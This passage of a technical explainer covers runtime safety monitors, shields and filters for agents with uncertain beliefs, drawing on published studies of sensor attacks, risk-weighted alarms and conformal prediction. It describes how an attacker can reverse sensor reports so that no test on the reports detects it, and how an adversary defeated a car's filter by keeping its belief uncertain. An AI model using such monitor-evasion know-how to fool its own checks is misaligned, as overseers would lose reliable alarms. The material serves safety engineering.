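If the model is right, the average total surprisal for six reports is 4.58 bits. The mixed sequence has almost twice that. Six reports split evenly 4% of the time if they are 85% accurate and 31% of the time if they are random, so one such sequence is weak evidence of a fault, but several in a row are strong evidence. The entropy of the final belief is 1 bit, the same as before the first report.

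The uniform sequence scores well below average. Under the model, six reports all agree with probability 38%, so a single run with always-false reports looks normal. But if the model is right, the probability that all six reports agree in each of five consecutive runs is below 1%. A monitor should therefore also flag surprisal that stays too low for too long. This wouldn't help with an agent that opens a door after one report, since either possible first report has probability 0.5.

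An attacker can avoid this check as well. Suppose the attacker reverses every report from the ordinary sensor, including the 15% that would have been wrong. The reports are then wrong 85% of the time, but they contradict each other as often as the model predicts. Because the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, each sequence of reports is as probable as it would be without the attack. No test of the reports alone can detect the reversal, however many reports the monitor collects.

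Learning models from data has a similar limit. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) found that expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden states, consistently produced models that predicted future observations correctly but had the wrong transition and observation probabilities. Such a model would pass the observation check, but an agent using it could still have wrong beliefs about the hidden state.

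*From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) gives conditions under which good predictions imply a good model. They include having at least as many possible observations as states, and having each distribution over states produce a different distribution of observations. Even under these conditions, the data can't determine which label belongs to which state. A Tiger model with the two doors swapped predicts every sequence of reports as well as the original model does.

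Some monitors measure surprise by how much an observation changes the belief. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) warns that this measure can overlook rare but important anomalies once an agent has a lot of data, because each new observation then has little effect. In the Tiger problem, a contrary report after six agreeing ones has a probability of only 0.15, but it lowers the belief only from 0.99997 to 0.9998, so a monitor that tracks changes in belief would barely register it.

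### Redundant sensors

A second sensor can expose false reports that fit the model. If two independent Tiger sensors are each right 85% of the time, they agree 74.5% of the time. If an attacker reverses one of them, they agree only 25.5% of the time. Ten pairs of reports would usually be enough to detect the difference. The agent would still need a third sensor or some other evidence to tell which sensor is at fault. If the attacker reverses both, they again agree 74.5% of the time, so comparing them can't detect the attack.

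*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) describes a program that keeps a separate belief about which sensors an attacker has compromised. The test system is a simulated cart that balances a pole. A wheel encoder measures the cart's position and velocity, a camera measures its position and the pole's angle, and a motion sensor measures the cart's acceleration and the pole's angular velocity. An existing detector raises an alert when one of the combined measurements looks wrong. Several sensors can affect the same measurement, so a single alert does not identify which sensor is compromised. The program uses a map of these connections to calculate the probability that each sensor is compromised. It then disables the suspected sensors and recalculates the recent state estimates without them.

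The program can also test a sensor that may be faulty. It compares two estimates of the state, one with that sensor and one without it. It then pushes the cart in the way that makes their predictions differ most, choosing only from pushes that should be safe under both estimates. The next measurement then fits one estimate better than the other.

In 50 simulations of each attack, the pole fell less often with this program than with any of the existing methods. In the longer attacks, it fell every time with the existing methods, because they rely on predictions that drift when the measurements are discounted for too long. Probing helped most in the two scenarios where more than one sensor was attacked. In one of them, the attacks on the encoder and the motion sensor overlapped. After the encoder attack ended, the version without probing still flagged the encoder as possibly under attack, because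 the continuing attack on the motion sensor triggered similar alerts.

The test conditions were favourable because the attacks added constant errors to the readings and at least one sensor was always sound. The program also assumes that attacks on different sensors are independent and that the detector misses 30% of them. If either assumption is wrong, the program's belief can be wrong too, as with any other belief. The version tuned on simulated attacks probes a sensor only when it puts the probability that the sensor is compromised between 0.5 and 0.59, so it does not probe a compromised sensor that it is confident is sound.

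### Tests with known states

The next table shows the external scores that a simple agent that always opens a door after one report would get in the four conditions of Zhang and Zhu's experiment. The log score is the average surprisal of the true state.

| Accuracy of reports | Entropy (bits) | Stated probability of the chosen answer | Observed frequency | Log score (bits) | Average rank of the true state |
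|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.610 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.610 | 1.15 |
| 60% | 0.610 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.235 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 0.610 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.486 | 1.50 |
| 0% | 0.610 | 0.85 | 0 | 2.737 | 2.00 |

Entropy is the same in every row, while the log score and rank get worse as the reports get less accurate. The log score equals the entropy only when the model is right. At 60% accuracy, the log score is worse than the 1 bit that an agent would score by ignoring every report.

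A bad log score can result from poor calibration, a lack of information, or both, and the score alone does not identify the cause. Rank does not reveal overconfidence. If the true state is missing from the belief's list of states, the log score is infinite and the rank is undefined, so a test program that drops such cases will hide the error.

A calibration curve groups test cases by the probability the agent stated and plots the observed frequency for each group. If the agent is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The agent that overrates its hearing would have a point at a stated probability of 0.970 and an observed frequency of 0.692. Errors can cancel within a group. If an agent states 0.85 in two buildings with equally many test cases, and is right every time in one but only 70% of the time in the other, the combined curve shows perfect calibration.

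The results of all these tests apply only to the conditions in which someone ran them. A sensor that passed may later break, or an attacker may start to interfere with it. If the true state becomes known after the agent acts, a monitor can continue the test during use. For example, a Tiger agent that opens doors at a belief of 0.85 has a probability of only about 0.003 of choosing wrongly three times in a row if its beliefs are well calibrated. This check would soon expose reversed reports, but only after the agent had met the tiger several times.

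Some external scores reward confidence too generously. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, object that uncertainty estimates for neural networks ignore whether the answers are correct. In their basic score, an answer with confidence C earns C if it is right and 1 − C if it is wrong. Like a reward based on the probability of the true state, this score encourages exaggerated confidence. They averaged it for four image classifiers on 2,500 images. ResNet-50 came first with 0.776 because it was right most often, in 75.6% of cases, although its average confidence in its wrong answers was also the highest, at 0.565.

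Dixon's validation study applies several external tests to a language model that estimates the state of the stock market. At each of 18 monthly decisions, the model gave probabilities for five states. No one can observe these states directly, so Dixon assigned the "true" state from the returns that followed. The p-value in the table is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the average belief were the correct rate.

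| State | Average belief | Observed frequency | Brier score for this state | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 0.074 | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.001 |
| Soft landing | 0.075 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.018 |
| Inflation shock | 0.165 | 0.167 | 0.142 | 0.984 |
| Recession | 0.136 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.092 |
| Crisis | 0.550 | 0.333 | 0.336 | 0.065 |

On average, the model assigned more than half of its probability to a crisis, but a crisis occurred in only a third of the periods. With so few periods, this gap could be due to chance, while the gaps for the AI boom and the soft landing are harder to attribute to chance. Dixon describes the results as exploratory.

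Dixon calls the calibration for inflation shocks almost perfect, but that judgment is based only on averages. A constant forecast of 0.167 would match the observed frequency exactly and give a Brier score of 0.139, slightly better than the model's 0.142. The model therefore showed no skill in telling which months would bring an inflation shock. The five Brier scores add up to 0.957 for the belief as a whole. A uniform belief over five states always scores 0.8, so by these labels the model's beliefs were less accurate than a uniform belief.

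Adding these beliefs to forecasts from market data nevertheless raised the investments' Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 1.60 to 1.68. Good results from an agent's actions are therefore weak evidence that its beliefs are right. Here, a belief that exaggerates the danger of a crisis may have led to cautious investments.

Dixon suggests that the model assigned several kinds of uncertainty, including recession fears and geopolitical shocks, to the crisis state because no other state on the list fit them better. The model may also have overestimated the probability of a crisis during ordinary volatility. The calibration results fit both explanations, but the first calls for a new list of states and the second for a change in how the model interprets evidence.

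## How safety monitors use the belief

Belief B = (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has the same entropy, margin and expected rank whichever cell of the corridor is dangerous. But the robot is in danger with probability 0.6 if there is a hole in the floor of cell 1, and 0.1 if the hole is in cell 5. A safety monitor therefore needs a numerical measure of how dangerous each state is, which these scores don't include.

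### Weighting the belief by risk

Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, give each state s a risk r(s), such as the probability of a crash within the next few steps from that state. The monitor averages these risks under the belief:

$$R(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,r(s)$$

A safety monitor raises an alarm when the risk R(b) exceeds a threshold λ. Suppose a staircase is just beyond cell 5, and the robot's chances of falling down it soon are 0, 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 from cells 1 to 5. The risk is 0.025 for belief A = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) and 0.175 for belief B. If the staircase is at the other end of the corridor, with the chances reversed, the risks are 0.75 for A and 0.675 for B, so A becomes the riskier belief although neither belief has changed.

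An example in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) shows how risk and entropy can move in opposite directions. A car starts on a dry stretch of road. From there it reaches an icy patch with probability 0.9 and slides off the road with probability 0.1. From ice it returns to dry road with probability 0.5, stays on ice with probability 0.25 and slides off with probability 0.25. The sensor identifies dry road correctly, but it reads "icy" both on ice and off the road. Only being off the road is unsafe, so that state has a risk of 1 and the other two have a risk of 0.

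After one icy reading, the belief is 0.9 for being on ice and 0.1 for being off the road. A second icy reading rules out a return to dry road, which leaves 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for ice and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325 for off the road. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a risk of 0.325/0.55 = 13/22, or 0.591. The last two rows of the table continue the calculation.

| Readings so far | Risk | Entropy (bits) |
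|---|---|---|
| dry | 0 | 0 |
| dry, icy | 0.1 | 0.469 |
| dry, icy, icy | 0.591 | 0.976 |
| dry, icy, icy, icy | 0.871 | 0.554 |
| dry, icy, icy, icy, icy | 0.966 | 0.216 |

An alarm that sounds when entropy exceeds 0.6 bits would start at the second icy reading and stop at the third, when the car is off the road with probability 0.871.

### When some choices have no probabilities

Junges and his co-authors also consider events to which nobody can assign a probability. Their example is an aircraft on its final approach while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The aircraft's perception system reports the vehicle's position with known error rates, but the monitor has no data on whether the driver will wait or cross. Each possible pattern of driver behaviour leads to a different belief, so the monitor has a set of beliefs. It computes the risk for each and uses the highest.

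In this example, the vehicle can be on the right, in the middle or on the left, and the middle is very dangerous once the aircraft has arrived. Suppose the reports are "right", "middle" and "left", and the driver keeps moving as the aircraft approaches. After the second report, the vehicle is in the middle with probability 9/13. After the third, it is in the middle with probability 0.0001 and on the left with probability 0.999. A monitor that recorded only which states are possible would have to use the highest risk among them, so it would assess the risk as if the vehicle were certainly in the aircraft's path.

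Junges and colleagues show that if a monitor drops very small probabilities to save computing time, the resulting error in the risk has no upper limit. In their illustration, the monitor drops a state that has probability 1/4 in the belief. The next observation can occur only if the system was in that state, so the monitor assigns the observation zero probability and has no belief from which to compute a risk.

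The set of beliefs can also become very large. The monitor needs to store only the set's corners, the beliefs that are not blends of others, because the highest risk always occurs at one of them. However, some models with 2n + 1 states can produce 2ⁿ corners. The paper therefore offers a second method that does not store beliefs. It builds a copy of the model for each time step, sends every path that contradicts the observations back to the start, and calculates the highest probability of ending in danger. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the model and the number of observations.

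The experiments allowed one second per observation and used 50 random runs for each model. On an airport model with 41,820 states, the method that stores beliefs ran out of time in every run before the hundredth observation. The second method, with its faster solver, completed all 50 runs of 500 observations, averaging 0.9 seconds per run. But on a two-robot model with 377,101 states, the method that stores beliefs completed all 50 runs, while the second method completed 43 or 45, depending on the solver. The total number of states therefore mattered less than how many of them remained possible after the observations and how much the unknown choices affected the belief.

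### Verified and robust monitors

A monitor in a small device may be unable to update a belief at every step. Van der Maas and Junges replace the belief updates with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads one observation at a time and may raise an alarm. For the icy road, with a risk threshold of 0.25 and at most three readings, an automaton that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row is always right, because the risk is 0.1 after one icy reading and 0.591 after two.

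An automaton is correct if it has no missed alarms and no false alarms. A missed alarm is a sequence of observations whose risk is above the threshold but that triggers no alarm, and a false alarm is a sequence whose risk is below the threshold but that triggers one. Correctness depends on the risk, not on what actually happened, so an alarm at a risk of 0.591 is correct even in the 41% of cases where the car is still on the road. The designer may also set two thresholds, one for safe sequences and a higher one for unsafe sequences, and accept either response when the risk falls between them.

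Checking correctness means searching for a sequence that the automaton gets wrong. This problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but the program that builds the monitors can search without listing every sequence. When it finds a mistake, a learning algorithm uses it to build a better automaton, and the process repeats until the search finds no more mistakes. For models with thousands of states, the program produced monitors and proved them correct on 10²² sequences. The proof covers sequences up to a fixed length and assumes the model's probabilities are correct.

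In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that these probabilities are known. They learn lower and upper limits for each transition probability from simulated runs, and their monitor reports the highest risk under any model within those limits. On the icy road, suppose the probability of sliding off from ice is between 0.15 and 0.35, and the probability of staying on ice is still 0.25. After two icy readings, the risk is between 0.511 and 0.648. With a threshold of 0.6, the robust monitor raises an alarm, while a monitor that uses a single estimate of 0.25 for sliding off does not.

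The learning procedure starts with limits close to 0 and 1 and narrows them as data arrive. It then looks for observation sequences where the highest and lowest risks are still far apart and runs more simulations of those situations. Dangerous situations are often rare, so ordinary sampling would mostly refine probabilities that are already accurate.

Skurka and her co-authors compared the results with an ideal monitor, which computes the risk from the true model. In a task where one robot has to avoid another, a monitor that used single estimates underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences. The robust monitor almost always overestimated the risk. On all but one of the benchmarks for which the paper draws firm conclusions, it missed fewer dangers than the ideal monitor at every threshold, with a modest rate of false alarms. Two monitors that learned directly from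 data without a model, using regression and conformal prediction, were much less accurate, although the conformal one was designed for systems without random dynamics.

The exception was a simplified game of snakes and ladders in which the learner did not have access to all the relevant variables. The robust monitor sometimes underestimated the risk in this game, because its intervals protect against wrong probabilities but not against a wrong list of states. Learning did not finish within 12 hours on the larger of two airport models, and every method's output was far from the ideal on the smaller one. The robust monitor was also slower, taking 20 milliseconds per risk estimate on one benchmark, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the monitor that uses single probability estimates.

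### Shields that use only which states are possible

A shield blocks unsafe actions before the agent takes them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield to protect an agent that is still learning by trial and error. Without one, the agent has to take a disastrous action at least once to learn that it is disastrous.

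Their shield ignores probabilities and tracks only the belief support, the set of states that are possible given the agent's actions and observations. It allows an action only if, from every belief support that could result, the agent can still avoid danger with certainty and eventually reach its goal. For belief A, the support is cells 1 and 2, so the robot may move one cell east even if there is a hole in cell 5. For belief B, the support is the whole corridor, and the shield blocks the same move because the robot might be in cell 4.

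Shielding doesn't require anyone to estimate probabilities. Its guarantee holds as long as the designer has correctly listed which transitions and observations are possible. If the aim is only to avoid danger, the list may include transitions that never occur, as long as it includes all those that do. Carr and colleagues found that shielded agents could also learn faster, because they wasted no time on unsafe actions. Giving the agent the set of possible states without blocking any actions helped less and did not prevent unsafe choices. Agents trained without a shield still behaved unsafely at times.

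A shield of this kind can block too many actions, especially when sensors are noisy. In the Tiger problem, the agent can hear either report whichever door hides the tiger, so no number of reports rules out either door. A shield that has to prevent any chance of meeting the tiger would keep the agent safe by never letting it open a door, even at a belief of 0.9999, so the agent would only listen.

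### Conformal prediction sets

A monitor can also use labelled test data to limit the possible states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from each image, sometimes wrongly. Conformal prediction replaces this single estimate with a set of positions that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, where the designer chooses α.

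The method needs a calibration set, a collection of images with known positions that the network did not see in training. For each image, a program computes a score for how poorly the network rated the true position. With 99 images and α = 0.1, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the ninetieth as the cutoff. For a new image, the prediction set contains every position whose score is no higher than the cutoff. Unlike a credible set, the prediction set does not rely on the network's probabilities being right. Badly calibrated probabilities make the sets larger, but the guarantee still holds.

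The shield then allows an action only if it would be safe in every position in the set. For example, if the set contains "on the centre line" and "at the left edge", the shield blocks steering left. In the taxiing study, the aircraft was less likely to reach unsafe states with this shield than with one that relied on the network's single estimate.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means roughly that new images are like the calibration images and that their order doesn't matter. An agent's behaviour can violate this assumption. If pilots collected the calibration images while keeping close to the centre line and the shielded aircraft often drifts towards the edge, the network receives a different mix of images. Scarbro and colleagues would like to guarantee that each allowed action is safe with probability 1 − α, but they point out that this would be straightforward only if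 the calibration data came from the situations the shielded agent encounters.

The coverage is also an average over all images. If 5% of images show a wet taxiway and the set always misses the true position in them, the overall coverage can still be 95%. Even 99% coverage allows one miss per hundred images on average, so a long journey will probably include some misses.

Errors add up over time even when perception is perfect. Scarbro and his co-authors prove that if a shield allows only actions with a future risk of at most λ, the probability of reaching danger within n steps is at most

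$$1-(1-\lambda)^{n}$$

Over 50 steps, this limit is 0.395 with λ = 0.01 and 0.049 with λ = 0.001. The proof requires that the agent always has at least one permitted action, but a strict shield can lead it into "stuck" states where no action is permitted. Earlier shields avoided this by judging each action relative to the safest one available, which gives no overall guarantee because even the safest action may be very dangerous.

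### Intervals for perception errors

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, look for a compromise between single probability estimates, which can be too optimistic, and belief supports, which can be too strict. They assume the designer knows how actions change the state but has to estimate the perception system's error rates from limited labelled data. They compute a confidence interval for the probability of each possible output in each state. These intervals give a set of beliefs, and the shield allows an action only if it is probably safe under every belief in the set.

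In the Tiger problem, suppose the agent's hearing was right in 85 of 100 trials. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Scarbro and Mangal use, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.765 to 0.914 for its accuracy. After two agreeing reports, the belief that the door is safe is between 0.914 and 0.991. A shield that requires a probability of at least 0.95 would let the agent open the door if it used the single estimate of 0.970, but not if it used the interval. After a third agreeing report, the lowest belief is 0.972, so the agent may open the door. A shield that used only the belief support would never let the agent open it, however many reports agreed.

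An interval for each state also addresses the problem that the agent's behaviour causes for conformal sets. If the aircraft drifts to the edge more often than it did during data collection, the network receives more images from there, but its error rate on them stays the same. Conditions that change the error rate, such as fog, can still move it outside the interval.

The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals. In tests on four simulated tasks, including taxiing and balancing a pole on a cart, the method and its variants improved safety over existing shields. Computing the full set of beliefs was feasible only for the smaller models. Sampling beliefs from the set takes less computation and works on larger models, but it can miss the most dangerous belief and has no guarantee.

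### Entropy as a condition in its own right

These monitors and shields don't need a spread score, but other designs use one, usually together with a statement about danger. Jones, Schwager and Belta introduced Distribution Temporal Logic in 2013 to express requirements about hidden states and beliefs in one formal language. Temporal logics describe what must happen over time, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In this one, conditions can also apply to the belief, for example by limiting its entropy. They gave a procedure for checking such requirements while a partially observable system runs, and illustrated it with a simulated rescue robot.

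For the Tiger agent, one requirement might be "do not open a door until the entropy is below 0.5 bits". With two states, this is the same as requiring b_max to be above 0.89. One report is not enough to meet this requirement, so the agent has to wait until one side leads by two reports.

An entropy condition is appropriate when the agent's task includes finding something out. A rescue robot that has to report where the survivors are has not finished while its belief about their locations is spread out, even if the robot is in no danger. Entropy alone is not an adequate safety condition, because a corridor robot's belief has an entropy of 0 when the robot is certain it is in the cell with the hole. The designer could require both an entropy below 0.5 bits and a probability below 0.01 for the dangerous cell.

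### A safety margin that grows with entropy

Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, use entropy to decide how cautious an agent should be. Their agent does not know which of several types of environment it is in and keeps a belief over the types. When it plans, it assumes an imaginary adversary can worsen the predicted outcome of each action by moving probability from one outcome to another. The amount of probability moved, multiplied by the distance between the outcomes, can total at most βH(b), where H(b) is the entropy of the belief in nats and β is a weight the designer sets.

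If an action can end only in success or catastrophe, a distance D apart, this amounts to adding a margin to the probability of catastrophe:

$$p = q + \frac{\beta\,H(b)}{D}$$

where q is the probability according to the belief, and p cannot exceed 1. With β and D both equal to 1, an agent that is 99% sure of a harmless environment treats a risk of 0.01 as 0.066. At 85%, it treats a risk of 0.15 as 0.573. The margin disappears as the agent becomes certain.

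The paper's worked example is a bridge that the agent can cross by sprinting or crawling. Sprinting costs 1 point and crawling costs 20. Reaching the other side earns 100 points, and falling loses 1,000. Crawling always succeeds, but sprinting succeeds only if conditions are benign. Let x be the probability that they are. Except at low values of x, where p would exceed 1, the values of the two actions with the margin are

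sprint: −1001 + 1100x − 1100H

crawl: 80 − 1100H

The agent switches from crawling to sprinting when the two values are equal. The entropy term is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves 1100x = 1081, or x ≈ 0.983. An agent with no margin would switch at the same point.

| Probability of benign conditions | Sprint, no margin | Crawl, no margin | Sprint, with margin | Crawl, with margin |
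|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −66 | 80 | −531 | −385 |
| 0.983 | 80 | 80 | −16 | −16 |
| 0.99 | 88 | 80 | 26 | 18 |

The example shows that a large penalty for falling makes an agent wait until it is nearly certain, but not that entropy makes it more cautious. Ganguly and Křetínský note that the switching point does not depend on β here, which holds only when both actions face the same margin. They do in this example because the adversary can make even a crawling agent fall. If crawling were exempt from the margin, entropy would affect the decision, and the agent would not sprint until x reached about 0.998 with β = 1, or 0.996 with β = 0.5.

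They prove that the value of the agent's plan lies between the value for an agent whose margin never shrinks and the average value the agent could get if it knew the type. They say this limits the plan's value but doesn't guarantee how the agent behaves while it runs. They have not yet tested the method on a large problem.

Using entropy also brings back the problem of labels. Suppose the agent is certain that conditions are benign but assigns probability 0.5 to each of two equally harmless types. The entropy is 0.693 nats, so with β = 1 the agent adds 0.693 to the probability of a fall, although its doubt has nothing to do with falling. But an agent that is confidently wrong about the type adds almost no safety margin.

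### Filters that plan with future beliefs

A safety filter checks each action a robot proposes and replaces any that could lead to an accident. A standard filter considers only physical positions and speeds, and it has to allow for anything other people might do. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) studies a filter that also considers the robot's belief about the other person and how that belief will change as the robot observes more.

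In the simulated test, a self-driving car meets a person crossing the road. The car's belief covers two types of person, a pedestrian or a much faster Segway rider, and nine possible destinations. The filter accounts for the movements possible under each hypothesis whose probability is above a threshold, which is 0.2 for the type of person. If the probability of a pedestrian is 85%, the probability of a Segway rider is only 15%, so the filter temporarily ignores movements that only a Segway rider could make. At 50%, it has to allow for both. A more concentrated belief therefore gives the car more freedom, but the effect depends on which hypotheses remain above the threshold, not on a spread score.

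Hu ran 1,000 trials against an opponent trained to cause accidents. The car stayed safe in 94.3% of trials and completed its task in 99.8% when it used the belief-space filter, compared with 77.7% and 37.6% when it used a filter that considered only physical states. The opponent learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief about the type of person close to uniform, so the car could not identify the type in time.

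Deception produced high entropy in this case, but the always-false reports in the Tiger problem produced low entropy, so a monitor cannot treat either as a reliable sign of an attack. With a near-uniform belief, the filter at least still accounts for both types. It is more vulnerable when it has excluded a hypothesis too soon and the person then moves in a way it did not allow for.

In 475 of the 20,000 simulated encounters in Hu's verification tests, the person made a movement that the filter had excluded. Of these, 338 ended unsafely, compared with only 100 of the other 19,525. These wrong inferences occurred in 2.4% of encounters but accounted for 77% of the failures.

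Hu therefore trained a separate classifier to predict from the starting positions and the initial belief whether the inference would be reliable. The filter operates only where the classifier predicts that it will be. In another 20,000 encounters, all starting in this trusted region, failures fell from 438 to 107. After allowing for sampling error, this certifies a safety level of 99.21%, up from 97.34%. The certificate applies to the simulated opponent, and a person with a different strategy could cause more failures.

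### Setting the threshold

Every threshold is a compromise between missed and false alarms. Here the terms refer to outcomes. A missed alarm means that the danger was real and the monitor did not react, and a false alarm means that it reacted to a danger that was not real. If a false alarm costs F and a missed alarm costs M, and the belief is right, raising an alarm is better on average when

$$R(b) > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

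For example, if an accident is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the threshold is 0.01.

How much a change in the threshold can achieve depends on which beliefs occur. Suppose a Tiger agent listens exactly twice and then chooses the more probable door, and a monitor raises an alarm if b_max is below a threshold. After two reports, b_max is either 0.970 or 0.5, so only three monitors are possible. The table gives the share of all cases that end in each kind of error. In both columns, the agent assumes that its hearing is right 85% of the time.

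| Required b_max | Missed and false alarms if hearing is 85% accurate | Missed and false alarms if hearing is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 15% missed, 0% false | 40% missed, 0% false |
| between 0.5 and 0.970 | 2.25% missed, 12.75% false | 16% missed, 24% false |
| above 0.970 | 0% missed, 85% false | 0% missed, 60% false |

Raising the requirement from 0.6 to 0.95 has no effect, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.98 makes the monitor raise an alarm every time. The error rates also change greatly when the sensor gets worse, even though the threshold and the agent's beliefs are calculated in the same way. A designer who chose the threshold in tests with a good sensor should therefore repeat the tests whenever the sensor changes.

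A required level of confidence must also be attainable. As in Bechhoefer's example, b_max has an upper limit when the hidden state can change, and a designer can calculate it. Take a system with two states that switches with probability 0.1 at each step and a sensor that is wrong 15% of the time. If the current belief in the favoured state is b, the prediction step lowers it to 0.1 + 0.8b, and an agreeing reading then raises it to

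$$b' = \frac{0.85\,(0.1+0.8b)}{0.85\,(0.1+0.8b)+0.15\,(0.9-0.8b)}$$

A series of agreeing readings raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.85, 0.953, 0.973 and then 0.976, before it settles at about 0.977. A monitor that requires 0.99 therefore raises an alarm at every step, and the operator learns nothing from the alarms. With a sensor that is wrong only 5% of the time, the limit is 0.994, so the belief can meet the requirement.

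Even an attainable requirement may cause frequent alarms. In the system with the 15% error rate, about 30% of readings contradict the one before. After such a reading, b_max is at most 0.876, so a monitor that requires 0.95 raises an alarm at least that often. A designer can find these limits before deployment by running the belief update on the best possible series of observations and on typical ones.

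The risk estimate also depends on when the monitor checks the belief. A belief of 0.977 right after a reading falls to 0.881 by the next step, because the state may have switched. If an action takes one step to have an effect, the monitor should compute the risk from the belief predicted for that step. When the other state is the dangerous one, the risk is 0.119 rather than 0.023.

### What an alarm should trigger

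An alarm is useful only if there is a better action than the one the agent was about to take. A monitor can use risk to decide whether to intervene, and the spread of the belief can help it choose a response. If the risk is low, high entropy may need no response. For example, a robot that cannot tell whether it is in cell 1 or cell 2 can carry on if the only hole is in cell 5 and its next move is safe from both cells.

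When risk is high because the belief is divided between safe and unsafe states, gathering information may resolve the problem if the agent can wait safely and the new observation can distinguish the states. After two icy readings, the car on the icy road has a risk of 0.591, and the entropy of its belief is close to the maximum for two states. With probability 0.205, one more reading from the same sensor shows that the car is on dry road. Otherwise the reading is "icy" again and the risk rises to 0.871. A camera that can tell ice from grass would settle the question at once.

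If the belief is concentrated on an unsafe state, more observations will probably only confirm it, so the agent should switch to a fallback. It should also switch when improbable observations suggest that the model or the sensor is wrong, because further readings from the same source may be just as misleading. In that case, the fallback should depend as little as possible on the suspect belief. In Hu's design, a car that starts outside the trusted region either uses a more conservative filter with a safety certificate for that situation or hands control back to the driver.

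Stopping is the simplest fallback, but it isn't always safe. An aircraft on its final approach cannot stop, so Junges and his co-authors consider aborting the landing and going around. A taxiing aircraft can stop, and Scarbro and his co-authors suggest ending autonomous control when the shield permits no action, and measuring before deployment how often this would happen. Handing over to a person takes time, during which the system still needs a safe action. The shields of Carr and colleagues block in advance any action that could lead to a situation with no safe way forward. If no fallback is guaranteed to be safe, the designer can compute the belief-weighted risk of each available response, including carrying on, and choose the response with the lowest risk.
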